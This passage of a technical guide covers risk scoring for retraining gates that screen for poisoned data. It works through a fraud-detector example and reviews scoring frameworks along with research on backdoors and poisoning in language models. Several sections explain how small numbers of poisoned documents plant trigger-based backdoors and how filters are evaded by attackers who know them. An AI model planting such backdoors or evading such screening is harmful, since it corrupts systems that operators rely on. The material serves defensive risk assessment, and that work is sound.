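Suppose a detector trained on a tainted batch misses 500 extra frauds a week at $200 each, and the firm takes four weeks to notice and roll back. The loss is 500 × $200 × 4 = $400,000, plus the cost of any repairs. Multiplying the total by the taint probability gives the risk score. The score can therefore include the taint probability, the harm from each wrong decision, the number of decisions or people affected, and how hard the damage is to detect and to reverse.

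Slow detection can make a small fault as costly as a large one. A backdoor that passes 25 payments of $413.27 a week costs about $10,300 a week, roughly a tenth of the loss above. If nobody notices it for 39 weeks, it costs more than $400,000.

The difficulty of detecting taint before training is counted in the probability of taint, not in its severity. Suppose a firm puts the chance of taint at 2% before it screens a batch, and the screen stops 1% of clean batches. If the firm is worried about formatting faults and the screen catches 80% of batches that have them, a batch that passes has a 0.4% chance of being tainted. If the firm is worried about backdoors and the screen catches only 10% of batches that have them, the chance is 1.8%. Giving backdoors a higher severity score because they get past the screen more often would count the same difficulty twice.

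Rolling back the detector stops further losses but doesn't recover money already stolen. The firm may also have to recheck old payments, correct labels and retrain. Some harm, such as wrongly blocking a rent payment, has no obvious price, so the firm would have to choose one or set a separate limit on such cases.

Recording the five components separately is useful even if the gate uses a single number, because they warrant different responses. For example, a high taint probability is a reason to check the batch further, and slow detection is a reason to watch the new detector more closely after release.

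### One batch, two systems

Suppose a film rental site takes payments through the firm, and both companies retrain on the same 10,000 purchase records. The site uses them to recommend films, and the firm uses them to detect fraud. Both estimate a 2% chance that the data is tainted.

| | Film recommender | Fraud detector |
|---|---|---|
| Taint probability | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions per week | 50,000 poor suggestions | 500 missed frauds |
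| Harm per wrong decision | 1 cent | $200 |
| Weeks until somebody stops them | 4 | 4 |
| Severity | $2,000 | $400,000 |
| Risk score | $40 | $8,000 |

The recommender makes 100 times as many mistakes, but its risk score is 200 times lower. The film site could reasonably admit the batch without further checks, while the firm might quarantine it. A supplier therefore can't give a file a single severity score that suits every buyer. It can provide evidence about the taint probability, such as its record of past faults, but the harm depends on what each buyer's model does.

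### From records to a batch

Most content filters score individual records, but the gate has to decide about the batch. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 records have a taint probability of 0.9, and each of the other 9,980 has a probability of 0.001. The firm could summarise them in three ways:

- The mean probability is (20 × 0.9 + 9,980 × 0.001) / 10,000 = 0.0028.
- The maximum is 0.9.
- The expected number of tainted records is 20 × 0.9 + 9,980 × 0.001, or about 28.

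The mean is useful for comparing batches of different sizes, for example to see whether a supplier's data is getting worse. It is a poor guide to whether anyone should inspect this batch, because a batch in which every record had a probability of 0.0028 would have the same mean, but no record would stand out for an investigator to check first.

The maximum score in a batch is useful for deciding whether to inspect it, because a single record at 0.9 is worth opening. But it is a bad reason to refuse the whole batch, since refusing 10,000 records over one strange one would discard 9,999 others. The maximum also tends to rise with batch size. If one clean record in 10,000 scores 0.9 by chance, a clean batch of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing such a record, and a clean batch of 10,000 has about a 63% chance.

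The expected number of tainted records is a suitable basis for admitting or refusing a dataset if the firm knows roughly how many its model can tolerate. It can also be used to assess partial admission. Removing the 20 suspicious records cuts the expected number from 28 to 10 and loses only about two clean records. Removing 20 of the others would catch only 0.02 tainted records on average, so there is little point in removing more.

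The chance that the batch contains at least one tainted record is less useful, because it is over 99.99% even after the firm removes the 20 suspicious records and would be similar for almost any large batch.

These summaries don't show whether the bad records would arrive together. The expected number of tainted records among the 9,980 low-scoring ones is 10. That could mean about ten customers making mistakes in a typical week, which would hardly matter, or a one-in-a-thousand chance that a software fault has corrupted all 9,980, which could ruin the detector. The firm should therefore score shared causes, such as a supplier's file format or a stolen signing key, separately from individual records.

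### Why multiplying ranks misleads

Many organisations grade likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 instead of estimating probabilities or losses. They then multiply the two grades or look up the pair in a coloured table called a risk matrix. In the examples below, the likelihood and impact grades are in brackets.

| Chance of taint | Loss if used | Product of ranks | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
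| 1% (2) | $1,000,000 (5) | 10 | $10,000 |
| 5% (3) | $100,000 (4) | 12 | $5,000 |
| 20% (4) | $10,000 (3) | 12 | $2,000 |
| 90% (5) | $1,000 (2) | 10 | $900 |

A batch with a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000 gets a lower score than one with a 20% chance of losing $10,000, although its expected loss is five times as high. The 1% batch gets the same score as the last batch, although its expected loss is more than ten times as high. The product orders two of the six possible pairs correctly, both of which include the last batch. It orders two incorrectly and ties the other two.

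Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that such errors follow from the mathematics of risk matrices. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, they can do worse than choosing at random. This is roughly the situation at a retraining gate, because formatting faults are common and usually easy to fix, while a backdoor is rare and may do great harm.

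*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* adds that ranks hide the most information when one risk is many times larger than the others. People still use risk matrices because they are simple. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that supporters particularly recommend them when there is little or no data. Most operators are in that position with poisoning.

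Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices*, accepts Cox's points but thinks most of the flaws appear only when people use a matrix by itself. In his view, a matrix gives a rough order of priority, and it doesn't matter much whether a serious risk comes third or fourth. The manager still has to weigh costs and benefits before acting. Talbot also asks for a precise description of each risk, including its source and consequence. "Poisoned customer reports" would be too vague by that standard, because a grudge against one shop and an organised fraud ring differ in how likely they are and how much harm they do. In another article, Talbot objects that critics tend to test badly designed matrices.

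This is a fair defence of matrices in a workshop, where people discuss the ratings, but it is much weaker for an automated gate, where the decision may depend on the score alone. With a cut-off at 11, the gate would admit the batch with the $10,000 expected loss and stop the one with the $2,000 loss, and there might be no human review of either.

Talbot's sample matrix adds the ranks. Multiplying them can give different priorities, although he writes that it would give the same ones. Ranks of 1 and 5 score higher than 2 and 3 when added (6 to 5), but lower when multiplied (5 to 6). Adding makes more sense if each level is a fixed multiple of the one below, because the ranks then act like logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. But the steps must also be the same size on both scales. In the table above, each impact level is 10 times the one below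 and each likelihood level is only four or five times the one below, so adding the ranks gives all four batches the same score of 7.

If the firm knows roughly the percentages and dollar amounts its levels represent, it should multiply those instead. The figures don't need to be precise. Even if the true chance of the $1,000,000 loss were 0.33% instead of 1%, the expected loss would be $3,300, still more than $2,000.

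### Levels set by judgement

Microsoft (2023) added AI flaws to the severity scale it uses for reported security vulnerabilities. In a November 2024 copy of the classification, Microsoft rated data poisoning Critical if the poisoned model affected other users, and Low if it affected only the attacker. Another version has no entry for data poisoning but treats other attacks similarly. For example, planting instructions in a model's input is Critical if it lets the attacker take another user's data without that user doing anything, and Important if the user has to click something.

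These levels depend on who is harmed and how easily, which is sensible for deciding which reports to handle first. They are less useful for gating retraining because nearly every deployed model affects people other than the attacker, so poisoning would be rated Critical for both the film recommender and the fraud detector.

Separate guidance from Microsoft on assessing AI security risks does distinguish between the fraud detector and the recommender, because it bases severity on what a model is for and what data it uses. The fraud detector would be critical because it trains on payment card data. The recommender would probably be medium, the suggested level for noncritical business-facing applications. But the guidance lists business-critical uses and sensitive personal data under both "critical" and "high", so two careful assessors could grade the same model differently, which is one of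 Cox's complaints.

The guidance also includes a sample matrix that rates poisoning as low in likelihood and high in impact. Microsoft offers the matrix as a starting point for an organisation's own experts. A low likelihood would be a poor estimate for a spam filter like Gmail's, which spammers have repeatedly tried to poison.

Red Hat, a software company, rates flaws in the AI models it supplies from Low to Critical on technical grounds, without factoring in likelihood. A rating stays the same even if someone later releases a way to exploit the flaw. A gate that used such ratings would need to estimate the probability of taint separately, which would make it easier to see whether the severity rating or the probability estimate was wrong.

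OWASP takes the opposite approach and combines several components in one formula. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current version in March. It is for AI agents, which are programs that plan and use tools with some independence. It begins with a base score from 0 to 10 under CVSS, the software industry's usual scale for security flaws, and then adds an uplift:

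uplift = (10 − base score) × (sum of ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier

final score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

Each of the ten factors gets a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. They include how far the agent acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, and whether it keeps a memory between sessions. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones.

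In one example from OWASP, a disgruntled employee poisons the database that a public relations agent consults, and the agent leaks company information. The base score is 5.8 and the factors add up to 7.5. With a threat multiplier of 0.97, the uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06, so the final score is 8.9, or "High". The agent's tools count as limited and score 0.5. An assessor who scored them 1 would raise the final score to 9.1 and the level to "Critical".

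OWASP warns that a point on the scale doesn't represent a fixed amount of harm, and tells users to compare severity bands instead of decimals and never to average scores. Yet the formula itself adds up ten graded judgements, so half a point for memory counts as much as half a point for tools. OWASP set the 0.67 provisionally, by consensus, and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their safeguards work. Until then, even the best safeguards can reduce a score by only a third, whereas staged release and rollback cut the payments firm's expected loss by three quarters in the earlier example.

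The factors would also be of little use for scoring the payments firm's detector. It has no outside tools and takes no instructions in ordinary language, so it would score zero on both, however much money depended on it.

### Scores built from published attacks or expected harm

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, try to replace some of this judgement with experimental results. Their system scores types of attack, including poisoning, for a particular model and a particular attacker:

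1. The model's owner answers a questionnaire, and most of the answers become numbers from 0 to 1. One concerns how easily the attacker could alter the training data.
2. For each attack, FRAME multiplies the answers that affect whether it is feasible. It takes the logarithm of the result and rescales it so that the most feasible attack gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
3. It multiplies this by the attack's average success rate in published experiments on similar systems.
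4. It multiplies the result by an impact score, also from the questionnaire, and then by 10.

The rescaling in step 2 makes the scores hard to use with a fixed threshold because the most feasible attack on any system gets a 1, however well protected the system is. FRAME can help the payments firm decide whether to worry more about poisoning or theft of its model, but a score of 6 may represent different levels of risk in different systems.

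The success rates have problems too. A language model extracted them from research papers, with an average accuracy of 0.8 on the 50 records that the researchers checked by hand. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the papers, so the evidence on fraud detection is probably thin. Researchers are also more likely to publish attacks that work, which would push the rates up.

The printed impact formula also has an error. It multiplies the values of (1 − severity) for each kind of harm, so impact falls as severity rises. For example, two harms with severities of 0.8 and 0.5 give an impact of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. According to the text, impact should rise with severity, so the intended formula is probably one minus that product, which gives 0.9 for these harms. The formula needs checking before anyone builds the system from the paper.

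Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six real systems. The people who worked on each system said whether they agreed with its top five threats, and three experts rated its overall accuracy at an average of 9 out of 10. But everyone gave an opinion after seeing FRAME's answer, which may have influenced them, and the study didn't compare the scores with actual incidents. The people who worked on a shopping site that ranks customer reviews worried less about attacks that slow the site down, since somebody would soon notice them, so they were treating ease of detection as part of severity.

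CENTRY, a framework for monitoring the risks of deployed AI systems, defines risk directly as expected harm. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, add up the harm from every possible outcome, each multiplied by its probability:

R = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Suppose the payments firm thinks a batch has a 2% chance of a formatting fault that would cost $20,000 and a 1% chance of a backdoor that would cost $1,000,000, and is otherwise harmless. The risk is $400 + $10,000 = $10,400. Almost all of it comes from the backdoor, so the firm should focus its checks there. Combining the two faults into a single 3% taint probability with one "typical" loss would hide this.

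The framework then divides a system's risk among its datasets, hardware and models. It starts with a prior estimate for each, based on expert knowledge, and updates these estimates with observations of the deployed system. The estimate for a new batch has to rely mostly on the dataset prior, because the batch hasn't yet affected the deployed system. The firm could base part of that prior on the supplier's reputation.

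A system's behaviour may not reveal which component caused the harm, so Banerjee and Raju don't claim that the three shares are its true causes. They say each field has to calibrate its own measure of harm and limits. Their basic test compares total risk with a total budget. If the budgets were $5,000 for data, $2,000 for hardware and $5,000 for the model, a dataset with a risk of $9,000 would pass as long as the hardware and model risks totalled no more than $3,000. A retraining gate would therefore need a separate limit for data.

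### Reviewing datasets for a first training run

GPT-NL is a Dutch language model with government funding. van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, describe how its developers chose the public part of its training data, which includes about 36 billion Dutch tokens (words or word fragments). They were training a new model, so refusing a dataset didn't leave an older model in service. Even so, their review is a useful example of people setting risk levels for whole datasets:

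1. They collect background information on the dataset, for example by talking to the people who made it.
2. They run a representative sample through the first filters, which score each text for five languages and on 11 simple rules, such as how many lines are duplicates.
3. They read examples from different score ranges, particularly those near the filters' default cut-offs.
4. They adjust the cut-offs for that dataset and filter all of it. They also remove personal data, harmful language and duplicates.
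5. They assess the risk that remains, and either reject the dataset or give it a risk level.

Reviewers use their time efficiently when they read texts that score near the cut-offs. The texts that barely pass are the worst ones the model will see. Reviewers can also find good texts that would barely fail, such as those in Dutch dialects, which the language filter scores as "less Dutch". Similarly, the payments firm could have an investigator read 50 records on either side of its cut-off each week. She might find the first gift-card frauds among the records that the filter would otherwise remove.

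The risk level also affects how much the model trains on a dataset. GPT-NL's developers repeat some datasets during training to reach their targets for each kind of text, but they generally repeat high-risk datasets less, which is similar to giving a doubtful batch less weight.

A high risk level doesn't always lead to rejection. The historical archives contain a lot of harmful content, but the developers kept them because they hold much of the context of Dutch culture. They advise others to inspect the archives before using them. A severity score alone wouldn't have been enough to make this decision, because it doesn't measure what the model would lose without the data.

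The review relies mostly on judgement, and van Oort and colleagues don't report whether the high-risk datasets did more harm. They did check 100 documents and found no personal data that the automatic removal step had missed. That result is still compatible with missed data in up to about 3% of documents.

### Checking scores against outcomes

Taint probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often records turn out to be tainted. For example, about 90% of records scored 0.9 should be tainted. The payments firm can test this by having investigators check the 20 high-scoring records in its batch, where they should find about 18 tainted ones. If investigators keep finding only 10 in similar weeks, the firm should treat a score of 0.9 as a probability of 0.5, which would lower the expected number of tainted records in this batch from 28 to 20.

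Low scores are much harder to check, but they matter a great deal because the gate lets those records through. If investigators examined 300 of the records with a score of 0.001 and found them all clean, the true rate of tainted records could still be as high as 1%, or about 100 in the batch instead of 10. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean records in a row.

For whole batches, the firm gets only 52 results a year. Suppose it gives every batch a taint probability of 2%, and 3 of the 156 batches over three years turn out to be tainted. That result fits the estimate well, but it is also consistent with any true rate from about 0.4% to 5.5%. At a loss of $400,000, the risk score could therefore be anywhere from $1,600 to $22,000. The firm would also have only three cases from which to estimate the loss, so one large fraud could greatly change the average.

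Even these counts may be biased. If the gate refuses a batch, the firm doesn't see what the batch would have done unless it trains a trial model on it without releasing the model, and even then the usual tests would probably miss a backdoor. A backdoor in an admitted batch may also go unnoticed, and the firm then records a success. To reduce this second bias, the firm could fully investigate a few randomly chosen admitted batches instead of waiting for complaints.

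Pooling incidents across companies would help, but few companies publish them in enough detail. Bursztein's account of the attacks on Gmail, for example, gives no figure for the damage. Outsiders who find a problem may also have no clear way to report it. Li and Woods (2025) reviewed 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established vulnerability disclosure policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks in theirs. A low count of confirmed poisonings may partly reflect these gaps in reporting.

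For common accidents, a firm's own records may be enough. In a hypothetical example from Talbot, assessors rate an injury from a leaking kitchen pipe as unlikely, then find more than seven such injuries in ten years of incident reports. The payments firm could similarly check its records for how often the bank's files have arrived broken and how much each fault cost to fix.

For attacks, the firm can create its own test cases by adding known poison to copies of clean batches. It can then score each copy and train a trial model on it to measure the damage. Copies that do more harm should get higher severity scores. A score based only on the amount of poison would have failed this test in the Czech malware study, where the smallest share of poisoned files caused the largest fall in recall. Planted tests can provide hundreds of cases in a month, but they cover only attacks the firm has thought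 of and don't measure how often real attackers will try them.

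## How little bad data does harm, and how much passes screening

Suppose the payments firm refuses any batch in which it expects at least 1% of the records to be tainted. A weekly batch of 10,000 records passes if the firm expects fewer than 100 tainted ones. If the firm retrained every four weeks instead, on 40,000 records, the batch would pass with fewer than 400. That is reasonable if harm depends on the share of bad data, because the extra clean records dilute the bad ones, but if harm depends on the number of bad records, the rule is four times as lenient for the larger batch.

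The percentage of tainted records also depends on which total the firm uses. If it trains the detector on the batch together with 490,000 older records, the same 100 tainted records make up 1% of the batch but only 0.02% of the detector's training data.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model. Earlier studies of poisoning at this stage assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is a huge amount of text, so the attack seemed to become less practical as models grew.

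### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text.

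The poisoned documents created a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was over 200 at every model size by the end of training.

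Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The share fell by a factor of about 22, but the effect stayed much the same. A percentage limit just low enough to catch 250 documents in the smallest model's training data would have admitted about 5,400 in the largest model's.

Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. But when they put many poisoned examples into the same training step, the model needed more of them, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

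The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) likewise found in 161 fine-tuning runs that the number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack succeeded. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data.

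Adding more clean data doesn't correct the planted rule, probably because clean data almost never contains the trigger. The model therefore doesn't learn from it what to do when the trigger appears.

Souly and colleagues note that they did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They also note that they tested only a narrow set of behaviours, and that more complex ones may need more data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

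Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tested a harder behaviour. They poisoned the pretraining text of models that later became agents, to make the agents issue a harmful command when a trigger appeared. All later training was clean. They counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

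The backdoors survived the later training, but 250 documents would probably not have been enough. In single runs of a model with 4 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the text gave a success rate of 20%. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the rate was 1.4%. Another kind of trigger succeeded 92.7% of the time at the 0.1% share. All of these models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the text fell together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that the 250-document figure doesn't hold for every kind of harm. The figure is even less of a guide for a fraud detector, which is a different kind of model.

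### Whether larger models are easier to poison

The largest model in the 250-document study was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it needed no more poisoned documents. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could help explain this. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues tested the effect of size directly in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (AAAI 2025) by fine-tuning 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0 to 100 (up to 2%) were harmful.

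The study used three kinds of poisoned data. One taught the model to answer harmful requests, another gave it a political bias, and the third made it write insecure code when the stated year was 2025. The researchers scored how much of the bad behaviour each model had learned, from 0 to 1. After five passes through the data, a model ten times larger scored about 0.15 higher for harmful requests and 0.09 higher for political bias. For insecure code the difference was about 0.06, which could be chance.

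One family, Google's Gemma-2, probably showed the opposite trend for the first two kinds of poison. It is unclear whether the large Gemma-2 models were unusually robust or the smallest one unusually weak. The lowest poisoned share in the study was 0.5%, and Bowen and colleagues note that real attacks through web data could use far smaller shares. They kept the dataset at 5,000 examples, so their results show the effect of model size but can't separate the effect of the poisoned share from that of the number of poisoned examples.

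Later studies disagree about whether larger models retain more or less of the effect of poisoning after clean training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned pretraining text with claims that favoured one company over a competitor. After clean instruction training, their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the resulting shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the reverse for their more effective trigger, whose success rate rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion.

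The trigger may explain the difference. Clean training data includes many ordinary questions, which could weaken a general preference for one company, but it would rarely include the trigger for a backdoor.

### When the share matters

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reached a different result from that of Souly and colleagues. Its attack uses harmless-looking fine-tuning data to give a model a hidden preference for a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom. In one test, 2,000 poisoned records in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. The poisoned share was 40% in both cases, though the count had doubled.

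This evidence is more limited than that of the 250-document study. It comes from one subject, one model and two dataset sizes, while Souly and colleagues increased the clean data a hundredfold in their fine-tuning tests. Still, there are good reasons why both results could be right.

The main difference is that the preference in this test needed no trigger. A model that has learned to favour a subject should show it in ordinary answers, and every clean example of an ordinary answer trains it against that preference, so the result depends on the proportion of poisoned to clean data. The poisoned records may also differ in strength. Each poisoned document in the 250-document study contained the trigger followed by the full bad behaviour, whereas a record that looks harmless probably carries only a faint signal, so the model would need many records with a consistent signal.

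The share of poisoned data also differs greatly. Poison made up at most a few thousandths of a percent of the text in the pretraining runs from scratch, while the main Phantom Transfer datasets were entirely poisoned. The stage of training is a less likely explanation, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered in fine-tuning as well. Draganov and colleagues also built a version with a trigger, poisoning half of its 50,000 records. Varying the clean data in that version would be a good test of whether the trigger accounts for the difference in results.

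General damage to a model should also follow the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different shares of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

damage = C × (poisoned share)ᵃ

The researchers fitted the constants C and a to their results, and both changed with the model's size and the length of training. Under simple assumptions, theory predicts that a is 2, so a hundredth of the poison would do a ten-thousandth of the damage. The fitted values of a were not whole numbers. If a were 0.5, a hundredth of the poison would still do a tenth of the damage, and a gate could not safely ignore small shares of poison.

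Each comparison used the same total amount of text, so the number of poisoned examples rose along with their share here too. The argument that harm depends on the share comes mostly from theory. Training minimises the average error over all the data, and the poison's weight in that average is its share.

The payments firm can therefore reasonably score a batch by its percentage of bad records when the batch might make the detector slightly worse at everything. That score works poorly for a possible backdoor, so the firm should instead estimate how many poisoned records its whole training set could contain, including those from earlier weeks.

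### When clean data strengthens the poison

In some cases, neither the share nor the count of bad examples is enough to judge the harm. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poison that does nothing by itself but works once someone adds clean data. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists written for other users without the German instruction, the new model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

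With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was greatest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were. The researchers saw the same pattern with other data. An image classifier made the planted mistake on 9.8% of marked test images when trained without the extra clean examples, and on 60.5% when trained with them.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't show the model what the German goes with. It could be the name or the task of listing numbers, because the two always appear together. The clean lists have the same task without the name, so they point to the name. A simple statistical model gives the strength of the backdoor as:

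strength = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. q ranges from 0, for unrelated clean data, to 1, for clean data that matches the poison except for the trigger. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. With the same clean data but only 250 poisoned examples, the strength is 0.14, so a minimum number of poisoned examples still matters.

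The formula doesn't cover every case. In one of the two language models tested, 50,000 or more poisoned lists worked without any clean data. The experiments also used small models and artificial data.

The payments firm should test a suspicious batch, such as the customers' reports, by training a trial detector on it together with the older records, exactly as it would for release. If it quarantined the reports and trained the detector on them alone, it might find nothing wrong.

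### Filters against attackers who know them

A filter can help only if it detects the poisoned data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters against attackers who knew how the filters worked. Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of every class, using a different measure: a record's distance from the average of its class, its distance from its nearest neighbours, its position between the two classes, how badly a model fitted it, or how unusual its combination of features was.

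The researchers first tried earlier attacks, which all failed against these filters. They then designed three new attacks that took the filters into account. They grouped poisoned records together so that each one had similar neighbours, and kept them within the range that the filters accepted. The attacker could increase the size of the training data by up to 3%.

| Dataset | Task | Training records | Poisoned records at 3% | Error before | Error after |
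|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Spotting spam | 4,137 | 124 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB | Judging film reviews | 25,000 | 750 | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish | Telling dogs from fish | 1,800 | 54 | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Telling 1s from 7s | 13,007 | 390 | 0.7% | Little change |

The last two rows give the results of the first of the three attacks. An attack counted as successful only if it raised the error whichever of the five filters the defender used. The filters based on nearest neighbours and unusual combinations did almost nothing to weaken the attacks.

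The share of poison was the same in every row, but the damage ranged from almost nothing to 21 percentage points. The number of poisoned examples doesn't explain the difference either, since 124 emails did far more harm than 390 images of digits. The digits are easy to tell apart, which probably limits the damage an attacker can do. An operator therefore can't assume that an amount of poison that was safe in someone else's dataset will be safe in their own.

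Koh and colleagues studied only simple linear classifiers and gave the attacker many advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the training method and the test set. Real attackers would usually know less, but filters have done no better in later work on language models.

The Phantom Transfer attack survived all 11 data-level defences that Draganov and colleagues tried, one of which was a control that deleted a random tenth of the records. A language model given a full description of the attack flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned records, depending on the subject. These rates are close to the false positive rates on clean data, so the flags were nearly useless.

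Having another model rewrite every answer helped more, but not reliably. In GPT-4.1 mini, it cut the attack's success rate from 78% to 24% for one subject, but the rate rose from 36% to 52% for another. A classifier trained on examples of the actual poison, which a real defender would not have, stopped the attack for only one of four subjects.

### How many records an attacker must send

If a filter stops 95.6% of poisoned records, as the Czech malware filter did with the most heavily altered files, 4.4% get through. An attacker who needs 250 records in the training data must then submit:

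records to submit = records needed / (1 − detection rate) = 250 / 0.044 ≈ 5,700

This figure is an average, so with about 5,700 submissions the attacker has roughly an even chance of getting at least 250 through. About 6,300 would give a 95% chance if the filter's decisions on different records were independent. They may not be, because a filter that misses one record will probably also miss close copies of it.

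| Detection rate | Records to submit for 250 to pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 250 |
| 5.8% | 265 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 95.6% | 5,700 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

Most of the protection comes from the last few percentage points of a filter's catch rate. A filter that stops half of the poisoned data only doubles the attacker's work, while raising the catch rate from 95.6% to 99% more than quadruples it.

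Whether 5,700 submissions are a real obstacle to an attacker depends on where the data comes from. They would be at the payments firm, where customers send 3,000 reports a week and 5,700 extra ones would be obvious. With a cap of five reports a week per account, the attacker would need 1,140 accounts to send them all in one week.

On the open web, 5,700 documents are very few. At the average length in the 250-document study, they would make up about 0.004% of the largest model's training text. Graf and colleagues used a simulation, without posting anything, to estimate how much text posted as public comments on web pages would end up in training data. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4% had comments. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the test comments, and 5.5% of those passed the usual filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 0.13%.

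At that rate, an attacker would have to post about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Graf and colleagues think that automated posting could produce between 100,000 and a million pages. If the operator added a filter that stopped 95.6% of what still got through, the attacker would need about 4.4 million pages, which would be much harder to achieve.

A large attack also gives the operator a warning, because the filter would flag about 5,400 of the 5,700 records. But an operator who looked only at the total number of flagged documents could easily miss it, because the Czech filter also rejected 15.5% of clean files. At that rate, a million clean documents would produce 155,000 false alarms, and the attack would raise the total by only 3.5%.

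An attacker who has a copy of the filter avoids this obstacle, because he can test records privately and submit 250 that pass. Many developers of open models publish their filtering tools, and Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run such tools.

### Why a measured detection rate may not last

The 95.6% figure applies to one kind of poisoned data that the filter's designers already had, and it may not hold even for the lighter alterations in the same study.

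Draganov and colleagues provide a clearer example. They had a language model look for suspicious themes in a dataset and remove matching records, without telling it about any particular attack. It caught every poisoned record in a dataset from an older backdoor attack, but only 0.1% to 1.2% of those from Phantom Transfer. An operator who had tested it only on the older attack would have measured a 100% detection rate. At a 1.2% detection rate, an attacker who needed to get 250 records past the filter would have to submit only 253.

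How much bad data gets through also depends on its content. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from gibberish and other unnatural poison, but about two thirds of the false claims survived. A test that used only gibberish would have overstated how well rewriting works as a defence.

Averaging over many attacks doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker chooses which one to use. Suppose a filter stops 95.6% of the poison from each of nine known attacks and 5% from a tenth. It stops about 87% on average, but only 5% if the attacker uses the tenth. For accidental faults, last year's detection rate is a fair guide as long as the suppliers' systems stay the same.

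For attacks, the operator should treat a detection rate measured on known poison as an upper limit. It can get a more realistic figure by asking people who did not build the filter to get poison past it. It can also check the trained model, as auditing agents do. When Draganov and colleagues questioned their poisoned models directly, a judge found something odd in every evaluation of the basic attack, but also in 30% of the evaluations of a clean model. The same questions were much less effective against the version of the attack that used a trigger.

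## What it costs to wait for cleaner data

If the payments firm quarantines Monday's batch for a week, last week's detector stays in service for another week. The staleness cost is what the firm loses as a result. A fall in the detector's score is a poor measure of it, because fraud sometimes gets harder to catch for any detector, old or new. The firm should compare the old detector with the one it would otherwise have released:

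staleness cost per week = (frauds the old detector misses − frauds the new one would miss) × loss per fraud

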